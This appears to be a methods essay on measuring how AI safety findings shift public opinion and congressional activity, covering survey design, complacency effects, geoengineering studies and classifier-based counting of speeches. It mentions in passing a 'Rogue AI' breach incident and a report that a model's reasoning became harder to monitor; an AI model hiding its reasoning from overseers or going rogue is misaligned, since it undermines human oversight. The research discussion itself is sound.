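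*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event of about an hour at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, gave a talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

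The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers recorded the midpoint of each, so the median jumped from 50% to 70% when it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A few people moving past 60% were enough to cause this. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people matched across both surveys gave the same answer both times.

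An hour is too short for the background trend to matter, which gives the survey an advantage over a pair of monthly polls. But people who had just spent an hour with the speaker may have felt some pressure to agree with him, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. About 180 people attended, 129 filled in the first survey, and 40 of those could not be matched to a second one. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early, the average would rise without anybody changing their mind.

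The audience had also chosen to come to an evening lecture about extinction. Before it started, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll of voters. This self-selection limits how far the result generalizes, but it isn't a flaw in the comparison. If the organizers had more applicants than seats, they could assign the seats by lottery and survey the people who missed out at the same time as the audience. That would give a fair estimate of the talk's effect on people who want to hear it. The estimate might be useful, since congressional staff also choose which briefings to attend.

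The other study concerns the Hugging Face breach. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the breach and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

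This is the most direct comparison so far between a warning and a real event, but the breach wasn't the only difference between the rounds. Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing, and the new script acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Meta's disclosure and the letters to OpenAI also came between the rounds. Focus groups are small, and one horrified participant can influence the whole room. Random assignment would fix most of this cheaply. A few thousand people could hear the August script in the same week, each randomly assigned to a version with either the warnings or the breach.

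It's also unclear whether the story affected support for any policy. In the first round, participants had supported the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If people already favour a rule because of jobs or children, a frightening story can add little to their support.

### When respondents have already heard the news

Pretreatment is exposure to the information before the experiment begins. Suppose a finding raises support for a rule by 5 points among people who learn of it, and reading it again has no further effect. If 60% of respondents already know about it, the experiment will show an effect of only 2 points, because the finding has already raised support among most of the control group. A researcher could therefore conclude that a famous finding had no effect when it had raised support before the experiment began. Detecting a 2-point effect also takes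 9,500 people per group, compared with 1,500 for a 5-point effect.

The Harvard survey gives mixed evidence that this happens. The average estimate rose by 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Among the ten self-described experts it fell by 4. But if earlier exposure had already raised people's estimates, the well-informed should have given higher ones before the talk, and they didn't. Perhaps they had heard the counterarguments as well, or had made up their minds. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the talk, which may have changed how much people thought they had known.

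It's better to ask participants whether they've heard of a finding before they read anything. The question can tell them about the finding, so researchers can list it among other news stories, including an invented one that identifies people who claim to have heard of everything. They can then estimate the effect among participants who hadn't heard of the finding. Such people are easy to find, since even in August most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face breach. But they probably follow the news less than average, so they may not react like the people the original coverage reached.

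A laboratory could avoid the problem by letting researchers run the experiment a few days before it publishes the finding. It would have to trust thousands of participants not to leak the result, so this approach would work better for a routine test score than for a break-in.

### When one text changes several beliefs

A text about one danger can change what readers believe about other things. Brodeur and colleagues' negative text was about electricity, but it also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The rise in support for regulation could therefore come from worry about emissions or from a more general dislike of AI.

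The political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey call the missing condition information equivalence. It holds if the groups differ only in their beliefs about the feature the researcher is studying. In their best-known example, telling people that an imaginary country is a democracy also makes them more likely to think it is in Europe, so an experiment meant to measure attitudes to democracies partly measures attitudes to Europe.

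Safety findings are especially likely to violate this condition. A report that a government institute found a model capable of breaking into a computer network informs readers about hacking. It also suggests that AI is more capable in general, that the government is testing it, and that the company allowed the testing. The capabilities may alarm readers, while the testing and the company's cooperation may reassure them.

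If the question is what reading the report does to people, all of these beliefs are part of the effect, and there is nothing to correct. They are a problem only when a researcher attributes the effect specifically to the danger. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey recommend placebo questions about beliefs that the text should leave unchanged, such as how competent the government is or how many jobs AI will replace. Dafoe and his colleagues also tested some remedies. Specifying background details in the text worked for those details and closely related ones, but not for others, and asking people to think in the abstract didn't work at all.

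Comparing the effects of positive and negative texts is also difficult when the texts differ in topic. Brodeur and colleagues' positive text was about heating and cooling buildings, while their negative text was about AI in general and named ChatGPT. The positive text raised support for subsidizing AI in heating and cooling systems by 15 points, and the negative text lowered it by 6. Good news may affect support for subsidies more than bad news does, or the positive text may have had a larger effect just because it was about what was being subsidized.

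Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so the other groups differed from it both in what they had read and in having just thought about AI. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a design in June for 1,500 people that separates these differences. Everyone watches an economics video. For some, it explains how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, and for the control group it explains the Coase theorem, an idea about bargaining and property rights. The experiment separately randomizes whether the later questions begin with a phrase that reminds people of advances in AI. The difference the phrase makes shows how much of an effect comes just from having AI in mind. An experiment on a safety finding could copy this design directly, since one of the outcomes is an index of support for AI regulation.

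### When one text stands for many

An experiment with one text shows only the effect of that text. To claim that safety findings in general raise concern, researchers need to test several texts, because findings differ and each can be described in different ways. Trippenbach and colleagues' messages about mental health scored poorly on average, largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Researchers who had tested only that sentence would have concluded that the whole theme was weak.

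Using more texts improves precision more than recruiting more people does. Suppose the true effects of different findings vary with a standard deviation of τ, and an experiment uses k findings chosen at random, with n people in the treatment group and n in the control group. For a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the standard error of the average effect is about

√(τ²/k + 0.5/n).

If effects vary across findings with a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points, an experiment that tests one finding with 4,000 people per group estimates the average effect with a standard error of 3.2 points. Doubling the groups to 8,000 people each barely changes the standard error, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of finding. Dividing the original 4,000 readers among 20 findings reduces it to 1.3 points.

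The findings must also represent the class the researcher wants to describe, so the researcher shouldn't just pick famous ones. It is better to draw 20 at random from everything the main laboratories and government institutes published in a year, including reassuring results. Using several headlines doesn't help if everyone in a group reads the same ones, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because the five headlines then count as a single text.

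### When respondents guess the aim

A demand effect occurs when people work out what a researcher hopes to find and give that answer to be helpful. The risk is greatest when a survey asks people how their own views have changed. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Someone who has just read about catastrophe can tell which answer the researcher hopes for, and may not remember exactly what they thought three minutes earlier.

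In Ward's experiment, concern rose after every story. This could be partly a demand effect, in which people guess a study's aim and answer to fit it, because they answered the same question before and after a story about AI doing harm. The difference between the victim and statistics versions is more convincing because both groups had equally good reason to guess the aim.

Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest that demand effects didn't explain everything in their study. Readers of the negative text thought much worse of AI's environmental impact than the control group did, but were no less keen on an AI-enabled thermostat. A respondent who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have rejected the thermostat too. The 29-point fall in belief is less reliable, because readers rated both their own opinion of AI's impact and what the text said about it on the same scale, and some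 may have treated the two questions as one.

Researchers can reduce demand effects by asking about policy in what looks like an unrelated survey, or by measuring something that requires effort. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, asked participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Researchers can also estimate how large demand effects are by telling a random part of the sample that they expect the text to raise support for regulation, and another part that they expect it to lower support. If the two groups' answers hardly differ, participants' guesses about the study's aim probably didn't matter much.

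### How long the effect lasts

None of the experiments described above included a follow-up with participants weeks later, a gap that both Field and Brodeur et al. list. In experiments on other political subjects, much of the immediate effect has often disappeared within a few weeks.

A follow-up survey can measure this, but it needs many more people. If an effect of 5 points falls to 2.5 after a month, detecting the remaining effect takes about 6,100 people per group. If 30% drop out, the researchers have to start with about 8,700 per group. Also asking about support for regulation before people read the text would cut these numbers by about half, if the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences over regulation, opened with similar questions, such as whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk. As in any panel,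 though, people may repeat their first answer.

The difference between the groups can shrink even if nobody forgets the finding or reverts to their old opinion. If the finding makes the news during the month before the follow-up, the control group will learn about it too. The follow-up should therefore ask what people have heard since the first survey. A follow-up that looks unconnected to the first survey also reduces demand effects, because few participants will remember which answer the researchers seemed to want.

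### Automated respondents

Most of these studies recruited people from online panels that pay per survey. Hoes and Gilardi, Ward, and Brodeur and colleagues all used Prolific, and Brodeur and colleagues paid 75 cents a response. At that rate, some panel members have a reason to let a language model answer for them.

Automated answers can inflate a measured effect as well as shrink it. If 10% of responses come from software that ignores the text, a true effect of 5 points will be measured as 4.5, which is a tolerable error. But a language model may follow the text more closely than a person would and give the answers it predicts a persuaded reader would give. Suppose the text raises support by 2 points among people and by 20 points among automated respondents. If a tenth of the sample is automated, the measured effect is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 points, almost double the true one. A larger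 sample from the same panel would narrow the margin of error but leave this bias in place.

The usual quality checks were designed to catch careless people. Brodeur and colleagues dropped the fastest 5% of respondents in each group and everyone who couldn't name the study's two subjects at the end. A language model can easily answer that question, and software can delay submitting. Excluding people based on a check made after they read the text can also make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The control group had read nothing about AI and the environment, so the people who failed the final question there may have differed from those who failed it in the other groups.

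Researchers should therefore put their checks before the text and analyse everyone who passed. To guard against automated answers, they can repeat the experiment with phone interviewers or on a randomly recruited panel, such as Ipsos's KnowledgePanel. If the effect is much smaller there, automated answers may have produced part of the original result, although people who join paid panels may also be easier to persuade.

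## How can a test tell alarm from complacency?

Most of the experiments described so far looked for signs that a text had worried people, but a safety finding can also reassure them. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that stops its models from deceiving users. Some readers will think the problem is solved, while others will learn for the first time that models deceive people and become more worried.

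A finding has an alarm effect if it raises concern or support for restrictions, and a complacency effect if it lowers them. The tone of the finding doesn't determine which will happen, so a researcher has to test for both.

### When opposite effects cancel out

Suppose 50% of the people in an experiment support mandatory testing of AI models. After reading about a finding, 8% of the sample switch from opposing the rule to supporting it, and another 8% switch the other way. Support is still 50%, so the measured effect is zero, as it would be if nobody had changed their mind.

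Recruiting more people doesn't show how many the text swayed, because each person answers either with the text or without it. If support is 50% in both groups, the text could have changed nobody's answer or everybody's.

Answers on a scale contain a little more information, because opposite effects usually spread the answers out. Suppose answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.3, and the text moves a random half of readers up by 0.3 points and the other half down by 0.3. The standard deviation rises only to about 1.33, and detecting that increase takes nearly 12,000 people per group.

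It's more practical to predict who will move in which direction, identify those people with questions they answer before reading anything, and estimate the effect in each group. Researchers should choose the groups in advance, because comparing many groups afterwards would produce false positives.

### How safety work can lead to more risk

Risk compensation means people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more recklessly. Training AI models on human feedback may have had a similar effect if more reliable models made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

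A small model shows how far this can go. Let S be the amount of safety work that outsiders have done, and C the capability of the system that a developer releases. Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and rises with safety work. The developer values a good outcome at C + k, where k is the value of life without the system, and a catastrophe at zero. It therefore chooses C to maximize

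e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Adding capability raises the value of success at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops adding capability when the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If k is 1 and S is 2, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. If outsiders double their safety work to 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance falls to 47%.

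This result depends on the developer always gaining from more capability. If the most capability it can use is 3, doubling safety work again to 8 raises the chance to 69%. The model also requires that fear of an accident is holding the developer back. A company already moving as fast as it can won't speed up when its systems become safer.

Safety research could also backfire without making anyone complacent. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online essay, argues that without regulation only cautious laboratories will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down and let reckless laboratories take the lead. It acknowledges that even the worst laboratories might adopt some safeguards, and that investors might prefer safe companies.

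Survey experiments can't test these arguments, because respondents don't decide which models to release. To study developers, a researcher would need outcomes such as release dates or the number of tests a company runs before a launch. The public and developers may also react differently to the same finding.

### Testing complacency about climate change

The best-tested version of the complacency question concerns solar geoengineering, proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. Critics worry that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. Researchers often call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone with cover may take less care to avoid a loss.

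Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, recruited 2,500 Americans through Prolific in March 2022 and analysed the 2,284 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Chance assigned each person to one of three groups:

- **Geoengineering (910 people).** They read a paragraph about climate change, then a neutral one about reflecting sunlight, including its risks and benefits.
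- **Climate control (678 people).** They read the same first paragraph, then one about ordinary ways of cutting emissions.
- **Unrelated control (696 people).** They read about racism.

The climate control is needed because any text about climate change might affect people's answers, even one that doesn't mention geoengineering. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, and the recruitment notice mentioned only "current topics", so participants were unlikely to guess the aim.

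People earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts. They could keep it or donate it to one of three charities, including one that worked on climate change. They also saw links to three real petitions, one of them on climate, and the researchers recorded who clicked. The researchers also asked people to rate, on five-point scales, their support for a carbon tax and their intention to reduce their own emissions over the next year. To encourage honesty, they paid a bonus to people whose answers were more common than other participants had predicted.

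| Outcome | Unrelated control | Climate control | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average climate donation (pence) | 3.16 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to reduce emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

The geoengineering text had no statistically significant effect on any of the five outcomes compared with the unrelated control. The largest sign of complacency was a 0.08-point fall in support for a carbon tax, after adjustment for respondents' characteristics (p = 0.08).

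People who read about geoengineering were less inclined to reduce their emissions than the climate control group, who read about cutting emissions. The difference was 0.20 points, significant even at the strict 1% level the researchers had set. They didn't count it as moral hazard because the geoengineering group was no less inclined to reduce emissions than the unrelated control group. The text about cutting emissions seems to have raised intentions, while the geoengineering text didn't.

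The right comparison depends on what people would otherwise have read. If a newspaper story about geoengineering replaces one about racism, the experiment suggests little harm to the climate cause. If the story replaces one about cutting emissions, readers may lose some motivation. Likewise, a reassuring AI finding might replace a football result or a report of a break-in.

The sample was also 57% liberal and 24% conservative. If geoengineering affects these groups differently, the national average could differ from the average in the experiment.

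### When a null result is evidence

A non-significant result doesn't by itself show that a text has no effect. An equivalence test addresses this. The researcher first chooses a bound, Δ, the smallest effect that would matter. With an estimate b and a standard error SE, the test calculates

t₁ = (b + Δ)/SE and t₂ = (Δ − b)/SE.

A large t₁ is evidence that the true effect is above −Δ, and a large t₂ is evidence that it is below +Δ. If both exceed 1.645, the researcher can conclude at the 5% level that the effect lies between these bounds. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits inside them.

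Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's estimate for the carbon tax was −0.084, with a standard error of 0.049. With a bound of 0.21 points, t₁ is roughly 2.5 and t₂ roughly 6, so the effect is very probably smaller than 0.21 points in either direction. With a bound of 0.14, t₁ falls to about 1.1 and the test fails. All five outcomes passed at the wider bound, which rules out changes of more than 5 percentage points in the chance of donating and 6 in the chance of clicking on the petition.

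Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect is probably too small to be relevant to policy. I think that goes too far for the carbon tax. A fall of 0.21 points is about 0.15 standard deviations, equivalent to nearly 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, which a legislator would notice. The experiment does rule out a collapse in support and makes a sizeable alarm effect unlikely, since the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to +0.01.

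The researchers also acknowledge that their neutral text, read among several others, may have been too subtle to change anyone's mind.

### Experiments that found other results

Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found a complacency effect in an American sample. Its size depended on the description of geoengineering. A very optimistic text, which suggested that people would have to do little more about the climate, lowered support for cutting emissions. By contrast, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found that information about geoengineering increased Americans' support for a carbon tax.

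An experiment with real money also pointed towards alarm. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or to spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, and those who had also read about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere bought 4.6. Chance could explain this difference, but adjusting for other characteristics raised it to 0.8 offsets (p = 0.011).

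But several of the adjustments used answers that people gave after reading, such as how morally obliged they felt to help the climate, so the adjusted estimate is less trustworthy than the raw one. The researchers also dropped 210 people who answered "don't know" to an important question, and some of them may have answered that way because of what they had read.

Of those who read about the spraying, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% said less. People whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets, so greater alarm doesn't seem to explain all the extra purchases. Merk and colleagues suspect that some people wanted to cut emissions so that nobody would need to spray the atmosphere. A reassuring AI finding could produce the same reaction if readers dislike the proposed fix.

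A text can also change beliefs without changing support for any policy. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested balanced information about solar geoengineering on 2,509 Americans. The information tended to make climate change seem more daunting and impossible to solve without cutting emissions, but average support for cutting them stayed the same. Support may have risen among people who were initially less supportive, who also had the most room to increase their support.

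In the largest of these studies, opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran three experiments using Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group, reaching about 340,000 users. One advertisement called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action", and its control version attacked the oil companies without mentioning geoengineering. Among users interested in the environment, 2.53% "liked" the group after seeing the geoengineering version and 2.71% after seeing the control, a difference well within chance. But compared with the control, the geoengineering version's like rate was 0.61 percentage points higher among conservatives and 0.74 points lower among liberals.

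If each version reached about the same number of people, the gap between conservatives and liberals has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The gap was also the most striking result from four different framings. Merk and Wagner attribute it mainly to the control advertisement, which appealed to liberals and put conservatives off, so geoengineering itself may have had little to do with it.

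### What people do and what they say

The same text can affect donations and opinions differently, partly because supporting a tax in a survey costs nothing. Donating also requires trust in the charity, and clicking on a petition requires believing that petitions work. In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's data, support for a carbon tax correlated only 0.23 with donating to the climate charity and 0.15 with clicking on the petition. A finding could therefore change one of these without changing the others, and a null result for donations is only weak evidence about votes.

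Even two measures of behaviour can give different results. Merk and Wagner showed liberals an advertisement that described solar geoengineering and told them not to let it distract them from cutting emissions. Compared with an advertisement only about cutting emissions, it reduced newsletter sign-ups from 2.06% to 0.89%. In a separate campaign with almost the same wording, likes rose from 2.70% to 3.07%, a change that chance could explain. Likes are public and take less effort than signing up, which is private. It's unclear which is the better measure of political support, and the longer message may have reduced sign-ups just because it was dull.

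Policymakers' expectations may matter too. In a laboratory game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite, participants who played citizens didn't become complacent about a climate disaster, but those who played policymakers expected them to. An official who wrongly expects a reassuring finding to make voters complacent might withhold it or hesitate to fund the research.

Gernot Wagner, who worked on the Facebook study, thinks public opinion is often not the main obstacle. In *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024), he said it "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". For AI, those interests include companies that could cite a reassuring finding in their lobbying even if it changed no voter's mind.

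### An experiment with two AI findings

Two findings from 2026 would be good for testing both alarm and complacency. In September, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers read that reasoning for signs that a model intends something harmful. In August, a paper reported that AI systems that do research had mitigated alignment failures, which are cases where a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend.

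The researcher is only guessing that readers will find the OpenAI report alarming and the August paper reassuring. Some readers may be horrified that AI systems are working on their own safety. Before the main experiment, a few hundred people who won't take part in it should rate how worrying each text is.

A 2×2 design randomizes each finding separately, so people read the alarming finding, the reassuring one, both or neither. In place of each finding they don't get, people read a control text of the same length, such as a neutral article about a new AI translation tool, so that everyone reads the same amount about AI. The texts should attribute the findings to similar kinds of source. Otherwise, a difference between the findings' effects might reflect how much people trust a particular source, such as OpenAI.

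The outcomes could include support for mandatory testing and an action, such as sending a message to a member of Congress. Participants could also rate how dangerous AI is and how well developers have the danger under control. A finding may raise both ratings, which would explain a lack of change in support for testing.

Suppose support for testing came out as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

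| | Control text | Reassuring finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Control text** | 40% | 37% |
| **Alarming finding** | 45% | 39% |

The alarming finding alone raises support by 5 points, and the reassuring one alone lowers it by 3. Among people who read both, support is 39%, only 1 point below the control group. Researchers who tested only a single article covering both findings would probably conclude that neither had any effect.

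The regression for this design is

Y = a + b·A + c·R + d·A·R + error,

where A is 1 for people who read the alarming finding and R is 1 for people who read the reassuring one. An alarm effect of the OpenAI report makes b positive, and a complacency effect of the August paper makes c negative. The interaction, d, is how much the effect of one finding changes when people also read the other. Here it is 39 − 45 − 37 + 40, or −3 points, because the alarming finding raises support by 5 points on its own but by only 2 among people who also read the reassuring one.

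Interactions are expensive to detect. Let N be the total number of people and σ² the variance of their answers. The main effect of the alarming finding is its average effect over both columns of the table, so it compares one half of the sample with the other. Its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it adds up the sampling error of four groups, each with a quarter of the people:

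4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The estimate of an interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. In the example, detecting the alarming finding's main effect of 3.5 points takes about 6,100 people in total. An interaction of 3.5 points would take about 24,600, and the 3-point interaction in the table takes about 33,500. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, and detecting one that is half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many people.

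Most researchers could therefore afford to test whether each finding causes alarm or complacency, but not how the two combine. Asking people about their support before they read anything would again reduce the cost, but the experiment would still need several findings of each kind.

If a finding has no significant effect, an equivalence test could then check whether any effect is too small to matter. The researcher would set the bound for "too small" before seeing the data, perhaps at 3 points. If the true main effect is zero, the experiment needs about 9,100 people in total for an 80% chance of showing that the effect lies within ±3 points, slightly more than the 8,400 needed to detect a 3-point effect. With 2,000 people, the test would almost never show this, even if the finding had no effect.

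A finding that passes the test might still have alarmed some people and reassured others. The researcher could check by running the test separately on people who were worried about AI before the experiment and people who weren't. Each group would need 9,100 people.

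## What can speeches, hearings and bills reveal?

Experiments measure what people think after reading about a finding. Congress publishes its speeches, hearings and bills, which record what legislators say and do. A researcher can count how often AI risk, or one particular finding, appears in these documents before and after the finding is published.

Unlike pollsters, researchers who analyze text don't have to plan ahead to get a baseline, because the earlier records already exist. But it's best to choose the search terms before counting anything, so that the results don't influence the choice, just as experimenters choose their subgroups in advance.

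### Assembling the documents

Researchers usually get floor speeches from the Congressional Record, the official transcript of House and Senate proceedings. Aroyehun (2026) used it in *Politics of Feelings* to study emotion in speeches from 1973 to 2024. Aroyehun removed duplicates, speeches with missing information and speeches of fewer than ten words, and used a language model to remove purely procedural remarks, such as motions to adjourn. That left 1,766,113 speeches, or about 34,000 a year.

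Removing procedural remarks matters because researchers usually report the share of speeches on a subject. If a busy week adds 500 requests for unanimous consent, the share about AI falls even if members discuss AI as much as before.

Researchers should count what witnesses say in hearings separately from what legislators say. At a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September 2026, METR president Chris Painter cited the Hugging Face breach as a case where more transparency would have helped, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. METR had investigated the breach, so Painter's mention of it is no evidence that the investigation influenced anyone in Congress, though a senator's mention might be.

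Members of Congress often introduce the same bill in both chambers, or again in the next Congress, so counting each copy would exaggerate legislative activity. A corpus of floor speeches would miss some responses, such as the letters that were among the first reactions to the July disclosures.

### Deciding which passages count

The simplest way to classify passages is with a dictionary, a list of keywords. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used one to study how Congress, the public and the New York Times discussed AI from 2017 to 2019. Members of Congress posted about 1.1 million messages on Twitter in that period, and keywords such as "machine learning" and "deepfake" picked out 1,477 about AI. Three more lists sorted these messages by frame, the aspect of AI they emphasized (ethics, innovation or competition with other countries). Schiff kept a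 keyword only if at least 75% of a sample of its uses fitted the category.

Anyone can inspect a keyword dictionary and rerun it, but it goes out of date. Schiff's list covers self-driving cars and facial recognition but not "frontier model" or "sandbox". Keyword counts also don't show which side a speaker is on. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A keyword search would count both a speech repeating that remark and a speech warning about AI risk as mentions of AI risk. The researcher therefore also has to code whether each passage expresses alarm or complacency.

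A trained classifier learns from passages that people have already labelled. Aroyehun used one that sorts speeches into 21 policy topics, with an average F1 score of 0.857. F1 combines two rates:

- Precision is the share of the passages the classifier flags that really belong to the category.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the passages in the category that the classifier flags.

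The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over the topics. AI safety isn't one of the 21 topics, so a researcher would have to label new examples, and older speeches contain few.

A language model needs only written instructions, and it can answer harder questions, such as whether a speaker is citing a finding or a warning. But its answers can depend on the wording of those instructions. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to score AI bills by how much they emphasize safety, national security and other goals. It notes that the outputs of commercial models vary across prompts and models, and recommends explicit scoring rules and a benchmark. A researcher should also use one version of the model for the whole corpus, because a change in how an updated model classifies texts could be mistaken for a change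 in Congress.

With any of these methods, people have to label a random sample themselves and compare their labels with the computer's. Schiff read 1,000 messages from Congress and 1,000 from the public. For the ethics frame, the dictionary's precision was 0.98 for Congress and 0.96 for the public, but its recall was 0.87 for Congress and 0.70 for the public, so it missed 30% of the public's messages about ethics. Aroyehun checked the emotion scores only on speeches that had scored high or low, which leaves out the borderline speeches on which classifiers usually make the most mistakes.

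### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If the error rates are known, a researcher can work back from the share of speeches flagged to the true share. Let p be the true share of speeches about AI risk and q the share that the classifier flags. Se is its sensitivity, and Sp is its specificity, the chance that it leaves an irrelevant speech alone. The flagged speeches are a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

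q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity 0.98, and the flagged share rises from 4% to 5% after a finding comes out. The true share rose from (0.04 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 2.6%, to (0.05 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 3.8%. Attention therefore rose by half, although the flagged share rose by only a quarter. False alarms hide part of the rise because they make up about half of the flagged speeches at the start, and their share of all speeches barely changes.

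Classifier errors also make the change harder to detect. With a perfect classifier, a rise from 2.6% to 3.8% takes about 3,000 speeches in each period to detect reliably. With this one, the same rise appears as 4% to 5%, which takes about 6,700. At the historical average of about 2,800 speeches a month, that is more than two months of speeches on each side of the finding. The researcher actually needs even more, because one senator may give ten similar speeches. Counting the members who mention the subject, rather than speeches, avoids that problem.

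Researchers often report precision instead of specificity, but precision is a poor basis for comparing periods because it rises when relevant speeches become more common, even if the classifier hasn't changed. In the example, it rises from 51% before the finding to 62% after it. A researcher who used the earlier precision to estimate the share of relevant speeches in the later period would get 3.2% instead of 3.8%.

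### When the errors change after the event

The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but a famous finding may change both. After the July breach, members had reason to talk about hacking, AI companies and "agents" in the same speech, sometimes in connection with ordinary cybercrime. Suppose the true share of speeches about AI risk stays at 2.6%, but false alarms from such speeches lower specificity from 0.98 to 0.97. The flagged share rises from 4% to 5%. A researcher who applies the old error rates would wrongly report that attention to AI risk rose by half.

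A dictionary can also miss a real increase. Members may start to say "rogue agents" or "sandbox" where they used to say "AI safety", and an older dictionary won't include the new terms. If the true share rises from 2.6% to 3.8% while sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.54, the flagged share stays at 4%.

The remedy is to hand-code separate samples from before and after the event, but small changes in specificity take large samples to detect. A fall from 0.98 to 0.97 requires about 3,800 irrelevant speeches in each period, more than most research teams want to read.

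Reading every speech that the classifier flags is easier. If it flags 5% of 2,800 speeches a month, the researcher reads about 140. Discarding the false alarms by hand removes the error from imperfect specificity, and the true share is then the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity. The researcher still has to estimate sensitivity in both periods, and the best way to limit changes in it is to use a broad classifier that flags too many speeches.

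### From mentions to copied text

What a researcher counts matters as much as how accurately. Four measures are available, and the evidence they give about a particular finding becomes stronger down the table:

| Measure | What it shows | How it could rise without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI risk | Members are paying attention to the subject | An election, an incident, or the background trend |
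| Mentions of a named finding | Members know about the finding | They cite it for a position they already held |
| Citations in official documents | Staff used the finding in written work | They decided first and looked for support later |
| Text carried over into a bill | Wording from the finding reached a draft law | Both documents copied a third |

Mentions of AI risk are the easiest to count and the least informative. In the second week of September 2026, such mentions had at least three causes. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning of human extinction, OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to ask for safety legislation, and Senator Josh Hawley had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also cites people close to the Senate negotiations who said that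 Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. If they are right, much of the Senate's activity that week followed a warning rather than a research finding.

Measuring alarm by tone has the same weakness. Aroyehun found that both parties have expressed steadily more fear in their speeches over five decades, so a researcher would have to separate a finding's effect from a trend that began long before anyone published AI safety findings.

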